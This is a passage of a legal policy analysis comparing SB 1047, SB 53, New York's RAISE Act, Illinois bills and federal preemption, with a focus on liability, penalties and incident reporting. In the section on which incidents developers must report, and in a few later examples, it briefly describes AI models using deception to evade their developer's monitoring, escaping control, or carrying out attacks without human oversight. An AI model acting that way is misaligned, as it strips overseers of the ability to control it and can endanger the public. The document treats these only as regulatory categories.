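Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation. Mowshowitz thought Newsom had vetoed the bill because he feared for the industry, because lobbyists had persuaded him, or because he hoped to run for president. He ridiculed the idea that Newsom would have signed a broader bill, since the governor had recently worried about small developers and was now complaining that the bill left them out. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accused Newsom of being "in the pocket of lobbyists". In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, blamed the technology industry's influence.

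MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* described the veto as unsurprising after intense lobbying, but the stated reasons as surprising. It also mentioned a local rivalry over Pelosi's seat in Congress, which interested Wiener and which Pelosi reportedly wanted her daughter to inherit.

Opponents of the bill gave simpler explanations for the veto. CalChamber and Lofgren said the bill was badly designed, and the investor Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "doomerism". But Ng also said that campaigners, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun of Meta, had been "instrumental in defeating the bill". People on both sides thought the campaign had worked, but they disagreed about whether it had won by argument or by influence.

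Opponents hired well-connected lobbyists, which shows that they had access to Newsom but not that this access decided the veto. There are stronger grounds for doubting his stated reasons. According to Wiener, the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be amended, and a governor who mainly wanted wider coverage could have asked for it. But supporters sometimes reduced the veto message to a complaint that the bill was too weak. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, noted that he had also objected to regulating by model size and to ignoring how people used a system. He could have sincerely held these objections to the bill's design while also listening to lobbyists.

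### Wiener's reply and the expert group

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". His main concern was enforcement. He said that companies' voluntary promises were not binding and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was an exaggeration, because anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, as Wiener himself had pointed out in July. But no law required those developers to write a safety protocol or let the state sue them for lacking one.

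The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, though it very rarely tries. The final bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 needed for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the required 54.

CalChamber thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. For 2025, it asked for clear definitions, consistency with national standards and "robust enforcement" against uses of AI that were already illegal, which again put the responsibility on users. CalChamber later wrote in a summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, that its concerns about liability and open source had never been resolved.

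Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked for the veto. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the group urged them to pass in Congress the parts of the bill they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "responsible guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (California Governor's Office, 2024, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*). Li had campaigned against SB 1047, and Mowshowitz took her appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had won Newsom over. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed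 AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reports that Newsom also ordered state agencies, including the Office of Emergency Services, to expand their work on catastrophic risks. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the experts. The law Newsom signed a year later built on their recommendations, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

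## SB 53 in 2025: penalties for broken disclosure rules

In June 2025 the experts whom Newsom had appointed on the day he vetoed SB 1047 advised him on how California should regulate frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) summed up their advice as "trust but verify": developers should have to disclose more about their models and safety practices, and outsiders should be able to check what they disclose. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow those plans, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public, but it does not require them to prevent catastrophes. The Attorney General can seek penalties from large companies that break these rules.

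### The working group's report

Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and much of the report is about what should count as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to look beyond harms that had already happened and to use history, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. They also cited warnings from the companies, such as OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

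The group took no position on any bill. It favored public information about safety practices and testing, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. It argued that companies should have to share their internal research on risk, citing the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

No chapter of the report is about liability, but *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a 16 July hearing, quotes a passage that touches on it. In that passage, the group suggested that industry-wide disclosure and outside verification could reduce companies' "liability exposure compared to the uncertainties of purely reactive litigation". The passage treats liability as a cost to developers that good disclosure might lower, and does not discuss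 using liability to make them careful.

The March draft of the report also discussed insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that the draft treated insurance alone as enough to make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company that victims cannot successfully sue has little reason to buy coverage. In a collection of comments by Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), the two added that liability is well suited to uncertain conditions if lawmakers define its scope correctly.

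The sharpest criticism came from two California advocates, one of whom had reviewed the draft. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) predicted that liability bills would stall until at least 2026, because the report gave no guidance to legislators, who might expect another veto. This was a reasonable reading of the politics, but their account of SB 1047 was less reliable. They wrote that the bill would have let harmed people seek accountability, and only after mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, and a single injury could have been enough for a state penalty.

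### From a whistleblower bill to a disclosure law

Until July 2025, SB 53 contained only SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener then added the disclosure rules. His 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented them as promises that leading companies had already made voluntarily and that the state would now enforce.

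The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost. But most of its duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, a company that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

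A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, the successor to SB 1047's safety and security protocol. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers publish a much simpler report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

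The disclosure rules concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Wiener's July text had set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, questioned that figure at a hearing, and her committee's amendments lowered it to 50.

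The Legislature did not specify how good a developer's precautions must be. It came closest in an opening finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A finding creates no duty, but an injured person's lawyer could quote it in a negligence case.

### How the penalty changed

The 8 July text left blank the penalty amounts for ordinary violations and for willful or reckless ones. At the 16 July hearing, Wiener accepted a scale based on what the developer knew and how much danger it created. On 5 September, he replaced the scale with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. In the table, "serious danger" means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

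| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in the July scale | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

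Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press and the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The $10 million maximum had applied only to repeat offenders who knowingly created serious danger. The maximum for a first offense of that kind did not change, and the maximum for the most minor violations rose a hundredfold.

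CalChamber and two other trade groups complained that, after the increase, a company could face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The final law allows no time for correction, so the complaint had some basis. However, a court would be ignoring the instruction to consider severity if it imposed anything near $1 million for a report filed a day late.

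The maximum penalty equals at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported for October 2026, the company took in that amount about every six and a half minutes. The committee's staff called SB 53's enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047.

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking its rules, not for causing a disaster. A company whose model helped to kill thousands of people would owe nothing under the law if it had published the required documents, followed its framework, told the truth and reported the incident on time. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, so a company that broke several rules could owe more than that even if nobody was hurt. San Francisco Public Press calculated that $1 million for a disaster with 50 victims comes to $20,000 per life, but in doing so it treated the fine as a penalty for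 the disaster itself.

### What the Attorney General can penalize

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause. It applies when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not meet the law's requirements;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its own framework;
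- fails to report an incident as the law requires;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company could therefore still be liable for a careless claim that its executives believed. The law does not similarly excuse a developer for departing from its framework. If a company promised to test whether each new model could help users make dangerous pathogens and then skipped one model, it broke the law, even if a sensible engineer would have thought that test unnecessary.

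Such strictness gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework may be safer from penalties than an ambitious one. SB 1047 would have created some of the same temptation, but a court applying it would also have judged the quality of the protocol. Under SB 53, a company can also weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The main pressure to promise more is public criticism, since anyone can compare the published frameworks.

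Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no penalty under this clause. For example, a company with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical incident, but the state could not penalize it under this clause for failing to do so.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. SB 53 does not provide for damages, and it mentions injunctions only for retaliation against employees. The Attorney General might still get an injunction under California's unfair competition law, because violating SB 53 is arguably an unlawful business practice and the Legislature preserved remedies under existing law.

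The state may also struggle to discover violations. In July the Assembly committee added yearly outside audits from 2030, reasoning that companies should not judge their own compliance. The September amendments removed the audits, along with whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted version, but SB 53 only requires companies to keep the redacted material for five years. The state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, and told legislators it could not carry out the law without extra funding.

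### Which incidents developers must report

A developer has 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. CalChamber objected that a developer may not know all the facts in 15 days, but the law lets developers amend their reports later.

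The final law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

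The July text was broader. It covered any unauthorized access to the weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. It also covered deception without requiring proof of increased risk. The committee had added a fifth kind of incident, the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, but the September amendments deleted it. Of the four kinds that remain, only deception is reportable before harm occurs.

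SB 1047 would have given a developer that discovered the theft of its model's weights 72 hours to report it if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The July version of SB 53 would have given the developer 15 days. Under the final law, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it results in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that somebody with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. A warning is therefore most useful before the thief has used the model.

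The September amendments also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July version included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version includes only cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a model step by step while it disabled a power grid, the attack could fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it did, unless the model had also evaded its developer's or user's control.

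### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, or of large fine-tunes of them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Test and safeguard models, and do not release one that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents, make no misleading statements |
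| Standard of care | Reasonable care | None, apart from the developer's own framework |
| Need for harm | Harm or imminent danger for most penalties on developers | None, though most reportable incidents involve harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Damages for the state | Yes, including punitive damages | No |
| Injunctions for the state | Yes, for any violation | Not mentioned |
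| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Effect on other lawsuits | Existing rights preserved | Existing rights preserved |

SB 53 partly reversed the compromise of August 2024. If a large developer never publishes a safety framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty without waiting for harm or imminent danger. But SB 53 allows these early penalties only when a developer breaks the disclosure rules or its own framework. A developer that has followed both does not violate SB 53 by releasing a dangerous model.

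These powers are close to the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. But Anthropic's proposal also included liability for catastrophes, which SB 53 leaves to ordinary negligence law.

The two laws differ greatly in the earlier example of the attack on water utilities. SB 53 sets no standard for testing, so the manager's refusal to fund the test would be a violation only if the company's framework had promised that test. Even then, the penalty for that violation would be at most $1 million. The company would probably not have to report the attack, because one death and $700 million of damage were below the law's thresholds and no one had stolen the weights or lost control of the model. The cities and the dead resident's family could still sue for negligence, and a broken promise in the framework would help their case.

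### Arguments for and against the trade

Wiener called the bill "very light touch" at a hearing on 11 September. He argued that safety rules would help innovation, because a disaster in an unregulated industry would provoke a harsh reaction. Woodside described disclosure as a way to gather evidence before writing more specific rules, since nobody yet knew which harms would occur.

Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing in its letter that without a legal requirement, competition could increasingly push AI companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. This is a good argument for a law that mostly repeats what companies already do, because companies can drop voluntary practices when they become expensive. It is weaker for SB 53 in particular, because a company under pressure can lawfully rewrite its framework.

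The Assembly passed the final bill 57–7 and the Senate 29–8. San Francisco Public Press reported that Newsom's signing statement described the law as protecting residents while pressing the federal government to set national standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he also presented it as a blueprint for other states. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, ranked it among the most significant AI rules in the country. Supporters could fairly say that SB 53's modest duties were worth more than SB 1047's stronger ones because SB 1047 was vetoed.

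Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 could also be made against SB 53, because SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for the richest companies. The working group had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. CalChamber quoted that advice to Wiener. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future. It told the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only legislators can adopt them.

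Critics of the final bill regretted the loss of the audit requirement, the narrower incident reports and the low penalties, and some pointed to New York's pending bill as stricter. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute thought even a small fine had some value, because she believed companies would otherwise have no reason to comply. Wiener's spokesman said the September changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but Wiener's staff would not say who had requested particular edits.

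To get a law Newsom would sign, legislators gave up the state's own claims for damages and its power to penalize careless testing. Injured people kept their existing rights. The loss is greatest when a developer is honest but careless, because such a company can comply with every part of SB 53.

### SB 813 and protection from lawsuits

Another 2025 bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, would have reduced developers' existing liability. Under the bill, independent nonprofit panels called multistakeholder regulatory organizations would write voluntary safety standards. Developers that met the standards could obtain a certificate that gave them some protection in court. A panel could revoke the certificate if a developer stopped meeting the standards.

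The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the protection in the bill's March version as civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. Pillsbury called it an affirmative defense, which the developer has to raise and prove, in suits over injury or property damage, with an exception for intentional misconduct. The developer of a certified model could therefore have defeated a claim even if the victim proved carelessness.

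By May, McNerney had scaled back his proposal. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. This would have changed little in law, because a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, but a certificate from an expert panel might have impressed a jury.

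Under the March text, the water company could have used a certificate to avoid paying for the $700 million of damage, even though its manager had refused to fund the test. That refusal would have been strong evidence against the presumption under the May text.

The bill would have given companies a reason to invite outside scrutiny, which the final version of SB 53 did not. But it risked leaving victims to bear the losses from a panel's mistakes. Panels that depended on developers for business might also have competed by being lenient. The bill tried to prevent this by having the Attorney General choose the panels and requiring them to be independent of the industry.

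SB 813 did not pass in 2025. McNerney amended it in January 2026, and the Senate approved it 31–7 that month, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. By July it had become a proposal for a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the bill title in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In August McNerney's office described a voluntary system in which independent verification organizations would assess AI models under the direction of the Government Operations Agency. The four functions the office listed did not include protection from lawsuits.

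LegiScan's *CA SB813* records final votes of 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate on 30 August 2026. Newsom approved the bill on 9 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026). The law gives developers a voluntary framework for the outside evaluation that the working group had recommended and SB 53 had dropped.

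## Liability in the bills of other states and Congress

Much of SB 1047's liability design reappeared in New York five months after the veto. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025 (Plural, 2025), and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. Their bill based its penalty on computing costs and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 contains neither provision.

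### New York's compute-based penalty

The March text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have let the Attorney General seek up to 5 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a developer's frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15 percent for any later one. These rates were half of SB 1047's, but they applied to the combined cost of all the developer's frontier models. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power to train each of three models would have faced a first penalty of up to $30 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation involving one of those models would have been $20 million.

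The sponsors did not adopt the compromise that Wiener made in August 2024, so the state did not have to show harm or imminent danger. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions and declarations, but not damages.

The formula used the computing cost "as reported by the large developer", a figure developers were to report each year with an outside audit. If a company broke the rules before its first report, or never filed one, the court would have had no reported figure to use.

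The draft also adopted SB 1047's rules on contract waivers and affiliated companies. The rule on affiliates mentioned the recovery of "damages", which the draft did not provide for, so the drafters probably copied it from California's bill.

The draft's safety duties were shorter than SB 1047's. A large developer had to write a safety protocol, record its tests and put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before using or releasing a model. The draft had no general duty of reasonable care and no list of factors for judging whether care was reasonable. It also set a higher threshold for critical harm of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Its definition covered only harm from weapons of mass destruction and from serious crimes by models acting with limited human intervention, and omitted SB 1047's separate category for cyberattacks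 and its catch-all category.

### Fixed penalties and a stricter test of causation

Bores and Gounardes amended the bill twice before the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. The 9 June version, also published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set fixed maximums instead of percentages. The penalty would depend on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047's formula would have produced the same figures for a model that cost $100 million, the cheapest it covered.

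The change helped the biggest companies most. A company that had spent $200 million on training its frontier models faced the same maximum penalties under either version. For one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million, and it would no longer grow with the company's spending. For a company that had just passed the bill's $100 million threshold, that maximum rose from about $5 million to $10 million.

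The June version also made it harder to connect a developer with somebody else's attack. In March, the draft had counted such an attack as a critical harm if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". The June text set three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm;
- the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
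- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or better safety procedures.

In the earlier example, a model cuts the time an attacker needs to build a weapon from three years to six months. That would probably have met the March test. Under the June text, the developer could also have argued that such an attack was possible but not probable, or that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped it. Defendants make these arguments in negligence cases, and the amendments brought them into the definition of critical harm.

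The sponsors dropped the audits, the whistleblower protections and the rules on waivers and affiliates. Bores's office thought New York's labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

By June the sponsors had also added a rule, absent from SB 1047, that limited the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState thinks this rule could help the law survive a claim that it burdens interstate commerce.

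The June text kept the ban on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState describes the ban as applying when the developer determined that the risk was unreasonable, but the bill had no such condition. A developer that wrongly concluded that its model was safe could still have violated the ban.

### The terms on which Hochul signed

New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed using a chapter amendment to replace almost all of the RAISE Act with the wording of SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law. She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused.

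Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators won some changes to her proposal. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, instead of California's 15 days, and obtained a new state office to oversee developers. They lost the release ban and the use of computing costs to decide which companies the law covered. The final law reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup that spends heavily on training but sells little has fewer duties.

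The parties also bargained over the penalty. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum of $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They settled on $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts the legislature had passed.

Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). That is a fair criticism of the release ban, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk. But vagueness is a reason to clarify a rule, and it does not explain why the maximum penalty for breaking a clear rule, such as the duty to publish a protocol, also had to fall by 90 percent. Consistency with California explains more of the result. The technology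 industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the alignment as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Bores told City & State that the deal had nevertheless shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Hochul later signed the chapter amendment, Senate Bill 8828, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (April 2026) reported. The amendment repealed the article passed in June and replaced it with a new one.

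| | March 2025 draft | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | 5% of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Injunctions for the Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
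| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Rights under other law | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

The penalty clause, now codified (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*), covers the same failures as the one in SB 53. The Attorney General might still obtain an injunction under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which allows one against a business that repeatedly breaks the law.

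The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the new office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is the law's only ban on using models, and there is no penalty for releasing a model that is too dangerous.

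### Private lawsuits in New York

Both the June bill and the final law rule out a *private right of action*, meaning a person cannot sue a developer simply for violating the RAISE Act. They also preserve every right and remedy under existing law, so victims can still sue for negligence.

Both versions also let a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Defendants can usually argue this anyway, so the clause mainly protects them from a claim that the new law removed that defense. The clause does not decide whether a developer must protect strangers from criminals who use its model, a question that SB 1047 would have settled for suits by the state. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to settling it than the final law did, because it required developers to keep dangerous models off the market. A developer with that duty could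 hardly have denied that it owed the public any care.

### The Illinois proposal to shield developers

In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026 to reduce developers' liability. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a company could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Some developers might have met this condition without doing anything extra, since companies that sell AI models in Europe may have to follow the EU's rules anyway.

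OpenAI backed the bill. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports that the bill's liability protection covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from biological and nuclear weapons.

SB 1047 and SB 3444 both called for developers to publish a safety plan. Under SB 1047, the plan would have helped a court judge whether the company had taken reasonable care, and victims would have kept their own claims, but under SB 3444, publishing a plan would have protected a careless company from victims' claims. SB 3444 would therefore have removed liability for negligence in the same disasters for which Wiener had wanted to add state enforcement.

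The shield would also have produced odd results near its thresholds. In the earlier example, a company's careless testing leads to $700 million of damage to water utilities and one death. That is too little harm for the shield to apply, so the company could be liable for all of it. If the same carelessness led to $1.2 billion of damage, with the copies of the model acting largely on their own, the company could claim the shield. The cities would then have to prove that the company knew of a serious risk and consciously ignored it, and they would recover nothing if they could prove only carelessness.

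SB 1047 covered only models that passed both its computing threshold and its cost threshold, while the Illinois bill defined a frontier model as one that passed either a computing or a cost threshold. The broader Illinois definition would have protected more companies, whereas broadening the definition in SB 1047 would have put duties on more of them.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. A better argument for some limit on liability is that a single disaster could bankrupt even a careful company if a jury later disagreed with its choice of tests, and fear of this could keep useful models off the market. American law already limits the liability of nuclear power companies for similar reasons, but it also requires them to buy insurance and contribute to an industry-wide fund that pays victims. SB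 3444's official summary lists no insurance requirement or fund, so victims would have borne the losses.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who heads its relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was consistent with the company's 2024 proposal that developers share liability for catastrophes. In Illinois, it supported another bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children.

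The legal scholars Munis interviewed also criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically disregards a defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that the bill set the bar "very low". Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model qualifies, but the bill's standard was lower than even ordinary negligence. Gabriel Weil, who had wanted SB 1047 to impose strict liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get almost complete protection in return for very little.

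Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question as he described it was broader than SB 3444, which would exempt companies only for the largest harms and only under certain conditions. Wisor expected the bill to fail. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

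### The law Illinois passed

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the bill that Illinois passed. Only five senators voted against it, and the House approved it unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports.

SB 315 follows the disclosure model of California and New York. Its penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. Legislators added a late amendment to clarify that the act does not create a way for private citizens to sue, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Unlike the shield in SB 3444, the amendment does not take away victims' existing claims.

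The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require one. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits, but legislators in California and New York removed them from later bills. An audit could help the state discover violations, and victims' lawyers could use an auditor's warning to show that the company knew about a problem. Anthropic, which had also criticized SB 1047's audit rules, and others raised concerns about the Illinois requirement. Legislators responded by specifying who could serve as an auditor and what the audit should cover.

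Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, though press accounts give 2028 as the law's starting date.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument supports SB 53's approach over a list of required tests. It is less persuasive against a general duty of reasonable care, because courts can apply that duty to new technology without further legislation.

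### The executive order and the first attempts in Congress

The federal government could still displace all three laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it by statute.

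Federal lawmakers were considering whether to block state AI laws when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The House had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill. The House text made an exception for general laws that treated AI in the same way as comparable systems. Ordinary negligence law would probably have qualified, but a law written specifically for AI developers, like SB 1047, would not.

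### The 2026 House draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) adds that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into law.

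The draft was stricter than the state laws in one respect, as it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

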